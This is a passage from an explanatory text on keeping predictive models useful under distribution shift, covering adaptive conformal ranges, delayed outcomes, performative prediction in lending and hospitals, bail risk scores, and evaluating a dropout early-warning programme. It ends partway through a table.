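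### Ranges that widen after misses

An institution that does not know how to correct a forecast may still want to know how uncertain it is. Conformal inference turns any model's predictions into ranges, using the model's past errors on cases that analysts did not use to fit it. If 90% of those errors were smaller than 3, the 90% range is the new prediction plus or minus 3. This works when the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. After a change the errors may be larger, and the 90% range will then contain fewer than 90% of outcomes.

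Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after every outcome. Let α be the share of misses the institution will accept, and let α_t be a working value that it updates as it goes. At time t, the range is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α_t of recent errors. Then

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the step size. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the value they used in their experiments, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045 and widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.0005 and narrows the next range slightly. Nine hits offset one miss, which is the right balance for a 90% range.

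Whatever process generates the data, the share of misses over T forecasts satisfies

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof is short. After T forecasts, the working value has changed by γ times the difference between the expected number of misses, αT, and the actual number. The working value always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so that difference must stay small compared with T.

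The guarantee needs no assumption about how conditions change, but it may take a very long time to become useful. With the settings above and a starting value of 0.1, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 forecasts, it still allows a miss rate anywhere between 0% and 28%. It guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 forecasts, or about 1,500 years of monthly ones.

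The method did much better in tests than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès applied it to the daily volatility of twelve shares. Ranges with a fixed α clearly failed for at least four of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges performed well for all twelve. They also tested the method on county results from the 2020 American presidential election, ordered from east to west. Coverage by the fixed ranges dropped whenever the count entered a new time zone, but coverage by the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90%.

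The share-price result depended on dividing each error by the volatility the model had predicted, which made errors in calm and turbulent periods comparable. With raw errors, coverage swung much further from 90%. An analyst therefore still needs some knowledge of what stays stable, even though the theorem doesn't require it.

Coverage can also be right on average but too low when an institution most needs it. Suppose a health department's ranges contain 95% of outcomes in ten quiet months and 65% in two months of an epidemic. Average coverage over the year is exactly 90%, despite the shortfall during the epidemic. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over time as a weaker guarantee than the usual one for conformal methods and lists several extensions since 2021. Gibbs and Candès prove that coverage at a typical moment is close to the target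 when shifts are small, but institutions worry most about large shifts.

A larger step size makes the ranges respond faster, but they may become too wide to use. With γ at 0.05, three misses in a row lower the working value from 0.1 to −0.035. No finite range corresponds to a negative value, so the method returns a range that includes every possible outcome, which a hospital can't use to plan its beds. Such a range can't miss, but each hit raises the working value by only 0.005, so the next seven ranges are all infinite. With γ at 0.005, it takes 23 consecutive misses for the working value to become negative, and until then the ranges may be too narrow.

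Even a finite range may be too wide to guide a decision. Suppose the default rate on approved loans jumps from 5% to 10% while the lender's model still predicts 5%. A range that extends equally far in both directions must run from about zero to above 10% to include the new outcomes. That range contains the lender's 8% limit, so the lender can't use it to decide whether to keep lending, even though every recent outcome has been near 10%. An intercept correction would move the centre of the range to 10% and let it narrow again. Gibbs and Candès likewise recommend refitting the model on recent data at every step to keep the ranges narrow.

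### When outcomes arrive late

All of these methods need recent outcomes. Gibbs and Candès assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast, and they list delayed outcomes as an open problem. The online retailer in the first section had to wait a year before it had any errors to add up.

Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, use early signs of the final outcome to shorten the wait for evidence of a change. Suppose a loan's outcome takes two years to observe, but the lender knows within six months whether the borrower has missed a payment. Among high earners in an older group, 10% missed an early payment. Of those, 32% defaulted, compared with 2% of the rest, so the overall default rate was 3.2% + 1.8% = 5%. In a newer group, 30% of high earners have missed an early payment. If borrowers with and without a missed payment default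 at the same rates as before, the overall rate will be 9.6% + 1.4% = 11%. The lender can stop approving such loans before the newer group's two-year outcomes arrive.

In general, let X be a person's background, Y₁ the early outcome and Y₂ the final one. The combined prediction is

E_new[ E_old[Y₂ | Y₁, X] | X ]

The analyst uses the older group to learn how background and the early outcome together predict the final outcome. The analyst then uses that relation to estimate final outcomes for the newer group, whose actual outcomes are still unknown, and fits a second model that predicts these estimates from background alone. The second model can score people who have just arrived.

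Bansak and colleagues tested this on asylum seekers in the Netherlands, whom the authorities assign to one of 35 labour-market regions. They aimed to predict the share of their first two years that people arriving in summer 2018 would spend in work. By then, two-year outcomes existed only for people who had arrived before June 2016, and one-year outcomes only for arrivals before June 2017. The relation had already shifted between those groups. A model fitted to arrivals from the year to May 2017 explained 12.6% of the variation in two-year employment among other arrivals from that year, while a model fitted to the previous year's arrivals explained 8.1%.

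The table shows average squared errors, multiplied by 1,000. In the altered versions, the researchers shuffled either half of the one-year outcomes, to weaken the early sign, or half of the older background records, to strengthen the shift.

| Data | Old two-year outcomes | One-year outcomes as a substitute | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 10.1 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Weaker early sign | 10.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
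| Stronger shift | 12.6 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Both | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

The combined method had the lowest error every time, by 20 to 25% on the actual data. The advantage nearly disappears when the early sign is weak, as the theory predicts. In the theory, the error due to the shift between the two earlier groups is proportional to the variation in the final outcome that the predictors don't explain, and a strong early sign leaves less of that variation unexplained.

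These errors are distances from the predictions of a model fitted to all the data, including later outcomes for the 2018 arrivals, not from the outcomes themselves. The employment gains are also simulated. Using the combined predictions to choose regions gave the largest estimated gain of the three, slightly ahead of using one-year outcomes alone. With the stronger shift, the one-year method led to slightly higher employment despite its larger prediction errors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

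Bansak and colleagues also used the Dutch data to test whether discarding older data would help. They fitted the one-year model and the second stage of the combined method only to the most recent year of arrivals. Both did slightly worse, even though the relation had changed, because the samples for each region became much smaller.

In a second test, on 3,033 Tennessee pupils, they predicted second-grade test scores from earlier results and created the shift artificially. The combined method again did at least as well as the alternatives, but no method could learn anything useful when the shift was strong enough.

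The combined method can also make predictions worse if a temporary event affected the newer group. If that group arrived during a pandemic and conditions have since returned to normal, the forecast will still reflect the pandemic, and the older data alone would have produced a better one. The relationship between an early sign and the outcome may also change. If the lender starts offering payment holidays, more borrowers will skip a payment without being any closer to default. Early signs don't solve the problem of selective labels either, because they exist only for accepted cases. Even among the loans the lender made, the interest rates it set using the model may have affected who missed a payment, and a model refitted to those records will include that effect in its estimates of the borrowers' own risk.

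## When decisions change the outcomes being predicted

When a lender sets interest rates from predicted default risk, its predictions can help cause defaults. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because using them changes the outcomes they predict. Lucas made a related point about government policy, but here the change comes from the institution's use of its own model. In the institution's records, this change looks like any other distribution shift, and the usual response is to retrain the model on newer data. Whether retraining works depends on how strongly the outcomes respond to the predictions.

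### Stable and optimal models

Suppose a lender sets interest rates from the predicted default rate θ, and the actual default rate is then

p(θ) = 3% + ½θ

If the lender predicts a default rate of 5%, 5.5% of borrowers default. The lender refits the model, predicts 5.5%, and raises interest rates, which brings defaults to 5.75%. The next two rounds give 5.88% and 5.94%, and the sequence approaches 6%. A prediction of 6% produces a default rate of 6%, so refitting no longer changes the prediction.

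Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. The stable model θ_S and the performatively optimal model θ_O satisfy

θ_S = the θ that minimises E_{D(θ_S)}[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

θ_O = the θ that minimises E_{D(θ)}[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

The stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that its own use produces. To find the optimal model, an analyst would have to evaluate each candidate on the data that using that candidate would produce.

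For this lender, the model with the lowest squared error predicts a 0% chance of default for everyone. The lender then charges low interest rates, which cut defaults to 3%. The prediction is three percentage points too low, but the average squared error is 0.030, against 0.056 for the stable model, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone repays. Squared error doesn't include the lender's income, so the lender might also go bankrupt at those interest rates. "Optimal" therefore means only that the model does best on the chosen loss function. In one of the paper's own examples, the optimal model exaggerates the difference between two groups, because exaggerated predictions push the groups' outcomes closer to certainty.

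Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the distribution of cases can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The distance moved is the smallest average distance that cases would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high γ means the loss rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point.

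Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. For squared error and a single predicted number, β and γ are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The lender's ε is ½, so each round halves the remaining distance to 6%. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

Stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. For this lender the limit is 50 percentage points, which is too wide to show that the two models are close. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they identify conditions under which an institution can search for the optimal model directly.

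### Retraining after a successful treatment

Suppose a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk of a complication is above 30%. One group has a risk of 40% without treatment and 20% with it. The first model, fitted before the treatment programme began, correctly predicts 40%. The hospital then refits the model to each new round of patients.

| Round | Predicted risk | Treated? | Actual risk |
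|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | no | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | no | 40% |

If each round has 1,000 such patients, the hospital fails to prevent 200 complications in every second round. No prediction is stable, because any prediction above 30% leads to a risk of 20% and any other leads to a risk of 40%. The convergence condition fails at the threshold, where lowering the prediction from 30.1% to 29.9% raises the actual risk by 20 percentage points, 100 times the change in the prediction. A smaller step across the threshold gives an even larger ratio. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

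Keeping the old data doesn't stop the cycle. If the hospital pools one untreated group with one treated group of the same size, the average risk is exactly 30%. That isn't above the threshold, so the hospital doesn't treat the next group. Adding that group raises the average to 33%, so the hospital resumes treatment.

A gradual rule can stop the cycle but still leave many patients untreated. Suppose the hospital treats nobody at a predicted risk of 10%, everybody at 50%, and a share that rises linearly in between. The group's actual risk is then 45% minus half the predicted risk. Starting from a prediction of 40%, repeated retraining gives 25%, 32.5% and 28.75%, and approaches 30%. At 30% the model is accurate and stable, but the hospital treats only half the group. Treating the whole group would reduce its risk to 20%.

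The hospital mistakenly uses the risk under its current practice when it needs the risk without treatment. If it records who received treatment, analysts may be able to estimate both. But once the hospital treats everyone in the group, it collects no new data on untreated patients. If better general care later reduced the risk without treatment from 40% to 25%, the hospital could not learn this from its records.

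In a 2023 study, Vaid and colleagues used 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate several versions of this problem. The data came from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission. The results below come from I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model leaves unflagged, so lower specificity means more false alarms.

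| What the hospital does | Simulated effect |
|---|---|
| Uses a model of deaths, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a model of deaths | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Successful treatment makes alarming measurements look less dangerous in the records, as with the lung patients who survived because they went straight to intensive care. This can affect even a hospital's first model for predicting deaths, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When two models run together and staff act on one prediction, they change the patient's condition, so the other prediction is out of date unless they collect new measurements.

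These losses depend on how often the simulated clinicians act on a prediction and how well their treatments work, so the ranges may not apply to a particular hospital, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that no way of updating the models worked in every case. Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate an updating strategy at each site before using it. They also want hospitals to record when a prediction influenced a patient's care, because most of the proposed remedies need that information.

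Retraining did help in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, which used emergency-department records. A model fitted to data from 2016 and 2017 scored 87.5 on later patients, on a ranking scale where guessing scores 50. Retraining every six months raised the score to 89.3, and retraining every three months was no better. The predictions could not affect anyone's care, so retraining only had to account for changes that the predictions had not caused, including the pandemic.

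A hospital therefore needs to know whether a shift comes from outside or from its own use of the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem. The hospital could test this directly by hiding the scores from staff for a random share of patients and comparing those patients' outcomes with everyone else's, but the patients without scores would lose any benefit the scores provide.

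### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can also do harm without retraining, and the harm can make it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. Its analysts fit a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse predicted survival, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones.

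The table uses invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind. Ranking accuracy is again on the scale where guessing gives 50.

| | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 45 | 57.5 |
| Treatment follows the model | 60 | 25 | 67.9 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model ranks patients more accurately because those with the worst predictions now do even worse. A hospital that monitored only the accuracy of the ranking would think the new policy had succeeded.

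A good policy can make a model's ranking of patients less accurate. If a hospital starts treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated, and the treatment works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the model ranks patients less well. The hospital might then withdraw a useful model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in ranking accuracy implies in a simple setting where the model has one yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and the old policy was to treat everyone or no one.

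| Old policy | New policy | If ranking improves | If ranking worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only low-risk patients | harm | benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only low-risk patients | benefit | harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | benefit | harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | harm | benefit |

In each row of the table, only one group's treatment changes. If the gap between the groups widens, either the healthier group has improved or the sicker group has deteriorated, and the old policy shows which. In numerical experiments, harmful self-fulfilling predictions appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases ranking accuracy rose by more than ten points. Hospitals rarely have such simple policies, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking past deployments that nobody evaluated properly.

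They also prove a result about calibrated models, whose predicted probabilities match the outcomes. For example, of the patients with a predicted risk of 40%, 40% have the complication. In the same simple setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

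That conclusion is too strong for umbrella problems, where the decision does not change the predicted outcome. For example, doctors can use a forecast of death to spare dying patients a hip replacement, and the forecast can stay calibrated. The conclusion does hold where treatment is meant to change the predicted outcome. A hospital then has to measure whether patients do better, preferably by giving the model to randomly chosen clinicians. Van Amsterdam and colleagues report that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance.

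### Outcomes seen only for some people

Feedback is harder to detect when an institution's decisions also determine which outcomes it observes, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a lender approves half of its applicants and 5% of those approved default. If the lender had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2.5%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 52.5%, if all of them would have. The lender can't narrow this range from its loan records without making an assumption about the applicants it refused.

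If loan officers use information that the lender doesn't record, refused applicants will differ from approved ones with the same recorded features, contrary to a common assumption. Suppose low earners default at 15% on average, but officers approve only the few with large savings, who default at 6%. A model refitted to approved loans will predict 6% for all low earners. Because this is below the lender's 8% limit, the lender will start approving all low earners, and the default rate on their loans will rise to 15%.

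A lender that approves a bad loan will discover the mistake when the borrower fails to repay. If it refuses an applicant who would have repaid, it has no repayment record to reveal the error, so errors that lead to refusals can last much longer.

*Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, describes related problems in public services. If police patrol an area more heavily because a model rates it high-risk, they may make more arrests there whatever the true crime rate. A model retrained on those arrests will then appear to confirm the original rating. At an employment office, if past policy gave training only to certain groups, the records will show little about how well training works for anyone else.

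If the lender approves some refused applicants at random to obtain the missing outcomes, it needs to approve enough of them to estimate the default rate reliably. With 200 loans to low earners who default at 15%, it would expect 30 defaults and a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is usually small enough to distinguish 15% from the 8% limit. With 50 loans, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the result would often be ambiguous. A court can't so easily release defendants at random to find out whether they would return for trial.

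### Risk scores and bail reform

American courts increasingly use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson (2018) argue that many places have adopted these scores alongside reforms that reduce the risks themselves, such as text-message reminders of court dates. Scores fitted to data from before the reforms will then make "zombie predictions", the paper's term for predictions that overstate the danger of releasing people because they rely on outdated data.

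Suppose 30% of a group of defendants used to miss court, and reminders cut that rate to 15%. If judges detain anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%, and still use scores from before the reminders, they will detain the whole group. Because none of these defendants are released, nobody can observe that their risk has fallen.

Retraining on new data would be right for this court, although it was wrong for the hospital. The court will send reminders whatever the score is, so the lower rate is the relevant one for its decision. The hospital stops treating patients when their predicted risk falls, so their actual risk rises again.

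Later evidence bears on this argument only indirectly. Much of it concerns the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed. UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* states that the original data covered about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. The institute's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* reports that 90% of defendants with the lowest risk score for missing court appeared, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. The share with no new criminal activity fell from 92% at the lowest risk score for that outcome to about 60% at the highest. The assessment was less accurate for violent crime.

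A2J Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) used arrests from January 2016 to January 2020. The rate of new criminal activity rose by a fairly similar amount with each step up in the score, with possible small exceptions in the middle of the scale. The outcomes came only from people the court had released.

These results show that the scores still sort released defendants by risk. They don't refute Koepke and Robinson, because a reform that halved every group's failure rate would leave the order of the groups unchanged. To test for zombie predictions, researchers would have to compare the failure rates a score implied before a reform with the actual rates afterward, and allow for any change in whom judges released.

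Evidence from Maryland about release itself is more encouraging. A 2017 reform limited money bail to securing a defendant's appearance, at an amount the defendant could afford, and left judges broad powers to detain dangerous people outright. Jelveh and Becker found that the release rate initially rose by about 10 percentage points, and later by roughly twice as much. Missed court dates and rearrests did not detectably increase. This suggests that many people held under the old system could have been released safely, though the study may have missed a small increase in either. The study examined a change in bail rules, not the effect of using a risk score built on old data.

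Fresh data would not remove every overestimate either. NAPSA, an association of American pretrial services agencies, argues that courts exaggerate risk by using an outdated and overly broad category of "failure to appear". If a court counts a defendant who misses one hearing because of a late bus the same way as one who flees, even an up-to-date model will overestimate the risk of flight.

### Models that account for feedback

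Some researchers have tried to include the effects of decisions in the model. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, distinguish forecasting an outcome from steering people towards a better one. If a school correctly identifies a pupil who is likely to drop out, and its support programme helps her graduate, the prediction will look wrong even though the programme worked.

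Their framework, outcome performativity, uses a function p*(x, a), the probability of the outcome for a person with features x who receives decision a. In the hospital example, p* is 20% with treatment and 40% without it. A hospital that knows both numbers can avoid the retraining cycle by treating the group whenever a 20-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth the cost of treatment. If that cost changes, the hospital can make a new decision without refitting the model.

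In practice p* may be too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo prove that a simpler model can still support decisions that are nearly as good, for every objective in a collection, as those of the best rule in a specified set. Their algorithm needs past data in which an institution assigned decisions at random. A school could collect such data by randomly allocating places in an oversubscribed tutoring scheme, but a hospital could hardly withhold a treatment it knows is effective.

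The framework also assumes that a decision affects a person's outcome but not the features of people who arrive later, so it doesn't cover applicants who close credit cards to improve their scores. An institution can look for such behaviour by checking whether features change after it adopts a model, though other causes may produce the same change. Kim and Perdomo extend their guarantee to some outside changes in the mix of people, but only if p* stays the same, which it would not in a recession that doubles default rates.

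Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, relax a different assumption. In the original theory, outcomes depend only on the current model. In theirs, the population's previous state matters too, so some groups may still be responding to an old lending rule after others have adjusted to a new one. For retraining to converge, they require

ε < 1/(1 + β/γ)

For squared error, ε must therefore be below ½ instead of 1. One of their examples shows why. Suppose a borrower's arrears, in thousands of dollars, equal 1 plus ε times last year's arrears plus ε times the arrears the lender predicted. The lender always predicts last year's figure, so each year's arrears are 2ε times the previous year's, plus 1. If arrears start at 1 and ε is 0.4, they rise to 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95 over the next three years and approach 5. If ε is 0.6, they rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and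 keep growing without limit.

Brown and colleagues also study a lender that waits for the population to settle before it retrains. Waiting can save work when some groups respond slowly. For the lender with an ε of 0.6, however, arrears would still rise with each refit, because they would settle at 2.5 plus 1.5 times the prediction.

An institution can disprove these conditions more easily than it can confirm them, because the sensitivity ε limits the response to every model it might use. A lender that has used three models has seen only three responses, possibly mixed with the effects of a recession. One large response would show that ε is too high, but the lender can't conclude from three small ones that it is low enough. A sharp threshold for an effective treatment is easier to recognise, since the hospital can see from its own rule that a tiny change in a prediction will change what happens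 to the patient.

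## What learning from a missed outcome requires

An institution can keep its model accurate, allow for feedback and still miss the goal that led it to adopt the model. For example, a school district might use dropout scores to choose pupils for tutoring, hoping to raise their on-time graduation rate from 80% to 82%. Four years later the rate is 79%. Perhaps the tutoring is useless, or few pupils attended it. A recession may have drawn teenagers into work, or the programme may work and the result was bad luck. The graduation rate is consistent with all of these explanations, and each calls for a different response.

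To choose between them, the district needs a goal and a forecast that it wrote down in advance, an account of how tutoring was supposed to work, outcomes for every pupil the programme affected, and an estimate of what would have happened without it. It also needs evidence that distinguishes between the possible causes of the missed outcome, and someone with the authority to act on the answer.

### The goal, the forecast and the steps between them

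The 82% target combines two forecasts, that 80% of these pupils would graduate without tutoring and that tutoring would add two points. If a recession lowers the rate without tutoring to 77%, a result of 79% means that tutoring added the two points the district expected. A district that had recorded only the 82% target might cancel the tutoring.

If nobody writes anything down, the target tends to change. In their research review *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) observe that organisations redefine their indicators of success and adjust their targets to past results. A district that resets its target every year to last year's rate will beat it about half the time, even if nothing it does has an effect. If the target hardly changes, the district may succeed or fail for years on end whatever it does.

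Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System shows the value of recording a forecast. An early paper on the system estimated that it would score 86 on a ranking scale where guessing scores 50. Perdomo and colleagues found that it scored 80 on four cohorts of about 215,000 pupils. That is still useful accuracy, but the recorded estimate lets the state see that the system fell short.

The account of how an action should work can be simple. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) borrows the "logic model" from programme evaluation, a diagram that links an organisation's resources and activities to its short-term results and final goals. In the district's case, the model flags a pupil, a counsellor reads the score and offers tutoring, and the pupil attends, passes more courses and graduates. Tests of predictive accuracy cover only the first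 step.

Liu and colleagues argue that adopting a predictive model changes the whole programme, so an evaluation should compare the programme's outcomes with the model to its outcomes without it, when staff would probably choose pupils by eligibility rules or their own judgement. Money spent on the model's data, staff and upkeep could instead pay for more tutoring. They cite theoretical work suggesting that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than targeting it better.

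Their examples show why the steps matter. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points. In an earlier trial, researchers gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool that recommended the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so anyone who looked only at employment might have concluded that the recommendations were bad when they had hardly been tried.

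In Wisconsin, login records from 2018 to 2021 show that about two thirds of districts opened the scores at least once a year. It is much less clear what happened next. A high-risk label might lead to counselling, tutoring or something else, depending on the school, so Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the label itself. The state could not have learned from a disappointing estimate which kind of help to drop.

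### Outcomes for everyone the programme affects

Leaving people out of the count can make an ineffective programme look effective. Suppose 1,000 pupils start tutoring and 800 graduate, the same number as would have graduated without it. Of the 150 who stop attending tutoring, 60 graduate. Of the 850 who finish, 740 (87%) graduate. If the district counts only those 850, it will wrongly conclude that tutoring raised the graduation rate from 80% to 87%.

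The institution also has to measure the outcome it cares about. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm for choosing patients for extra care. An initial evaluation used health-care costs as its measure and found that the algorithm seemed to treat racial groups alike. But Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they faced barriers to getting care. More direct measures of need showed large disparities.

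An average may not show which groups gained most. In 2011 Kentucky told judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. According to a study that Liu and colleagues summarise, judges became more lenient overall, but white defendants gained more than Black defendants at the same risk level.

### What would have happened otherwise

In 1955 Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff began a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and he said the programme had saved 40 lives and was definitely worthwhile. Campbell used this case in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) to show how much can go wrong when the only comparison is with the year before.

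The weather might have been drier in 1956, or more drivers might have worn seat belts. Governors are also most likely to order a crackdown after an exceptionally bad year. Such a year is partly bad luck, so the next will usually be better even if the police do nothing. The fall of 40 was the largest between 1951 and 1959, but three others were almost as large, and deaths had risen by more than 40 in two earlier years. Even if deaths were independent events, the difference between two such annual totals would have a standard deviation of about 25, so a fall of 40 is not very surprising.

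Campbell still concluded that the crackdown did some good. Deaths had gone up and down before it but fell every year afterwards, and in a statistical test the downward shift was unlikely to be due to chance alone. He advised administrators to work on chronic problems instead of reacting to one bad year, and to wait a year or two if the bad year might explain the improvement. The same caution applies to a district that gives tutoring to the schools with the worst results last June.

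Campbell wanted governments to treat reforms as experiments by trying a programme, finding out whether it works, and then keeping, changing or dropping it. He preferred random assignment with a control group. Where that was impossible, he recommended weaker designs and a list of rival explanations to check, such as outside events, changes in how officials measure the outcome, and people leaving the group being studied. A rival explanation counted against a result only if it was plausible in that case. An ordinary agency can use this method because it only has to check plausible causes, such as a year's rainfall, and doesn't have to rule out every conceivable one.

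### How the Wisconsin study estimated an effect

Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils at the cut-off using regression discontinuity, one of the designs Campbell recommended. Wisconsin's system predicts each pupil's chance of graduating on time, with a margin of about three percentage points either way. It labels a pupil high-risk if the whole range lies below 78.5%, so the cut-off is a prediction of about 75.5%.

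Perdomo and colleagues took pupils within one point of each cut-off, fitted a line to graduation rates on each side of it, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They used only districts that had logged in at least once a year.

| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Estimated change in graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
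| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The study began with about 215,000 pupils, but the estimate of the high-risk label's effect relies on fewer than 2,000 of them. The estimate's standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the label raised the graduation rate by nearly 10 points. Perdomo and colleagues point out that five points is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study could easily have missed an effect that large, so it is weak evidence that the system failed.

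The estimate could also be too high. The state advises schools to act on high-risk pupils before moderate-risk ones. If counsellors have a fixed number of hours, a label may only move help from one pupil to another. Suppose the pupils just below the cut-off gain 2.5 points and those just above it lose 2.5. The gap would be five points, although the school's graduation rate had not changed. A comparison at the cut-off can't distinguish this from a real gain of five points, which is one reason to measure outcomes for pupils the programme passes over.

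The scores were more accurate as rankings of pupils than as probabilities of graduating. They were consistently too low, and by more for some groups than others. White pupils with scores of around 35% and non-White pupils with scores of around 60% both graduated at a rate of 80%. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach these White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. It is unclear whether this widened any gap in graduation rates.

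Perdomo and colleagues argue for using only school and district data by comparing a model limited to those data with one that used all the data. The 11% of pupils that the full model rated most at risk had a graduation rate of 61%, compared with 68% for the 11% that the simpler model rated most at risk. If some form of help raises the graduation rate by five points at either level of risk, it does as much good in both groups. The argument depends on this assumption of equal benefit, which the study supports only with rough checks on subgroups. In The Markup (2023), Perdomo called the school-level approach "much more actionable", since a state can send money or training to a whole school, but the approach overlooks struggling pupils in good schools.

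### Chance and a two-point goal

Random assignment would remove many of these problems but not the problem of chance. Suppose the district tutors 1,000 randomly chosen pupils and compares them with 1,000 others. If the true rates are 82% and 80%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18/1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20/1,000) = 1.75 percentage points

That is nearly as large as the effect. In about 13% of such trials, the tutored pupils would do worse than the others even though tutoring works. If tutoring did nothing, the trial would still show a gain of two points or more about 13% of the time.

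| Pupils in each group | Standard error, points | Chance of detecting a true two-point gain | Smallest gain that counts as significant, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 21% | 3.4 |
| 3,000 | 1.01 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 6,000 | 0.72 | 80% | 1.4 |

Small trials can also lead a district to overestimate an effect, as the last column shows. With 1,000 pupils in each group, a gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least 3.4 points. A district that detected the two-point effect would therefore overestimate it by at least 70%, and would probably be disappointed when it extended the programme.

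These numbers apply if the district assigns individual pupils. If it assigns whole schools, it needs more pupils, because those in the same school tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 pupils per school and only 2% of the variation in outcomes lying between schools, the requirement triples to about 18,000 pupils in each group. The two groups together would include more than half the pupils in one Wisconsin grade. Analysts can reduce the requirement by adjusting for each school's past results, but most single districts would still be too small.

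Effects are usually small. Rossi's *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* proposes that the expected measured net impact of any large social programme is zero. The Georgia State result is an exception, so the law is better read as a warning against planning an evaluation around a large effect.

### Separating the causes of a miss

Once the district has a comparison group and a record of attendance, it can split the result into parts:

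graduation rate = b + s × t

Here b is the rate without tutoring, s is the share of pupils who attend, and t is the average gain for those who do. The district forecast 80% plus half of four points, or 82%.

| | Rate without tutoring, b | Share who attend, s | Gain for those who attend, t | Graduation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 80% | 50% | 4 points | 82% |
| Bad input: an unforeseen recession | 77% | 50% | 4 points | 79% |
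| Poor execution | 80% | 10% | 4 points | 80.4% |
| Wrong model: tutoring does not help | 80% | 50% | 0 points | 80% |

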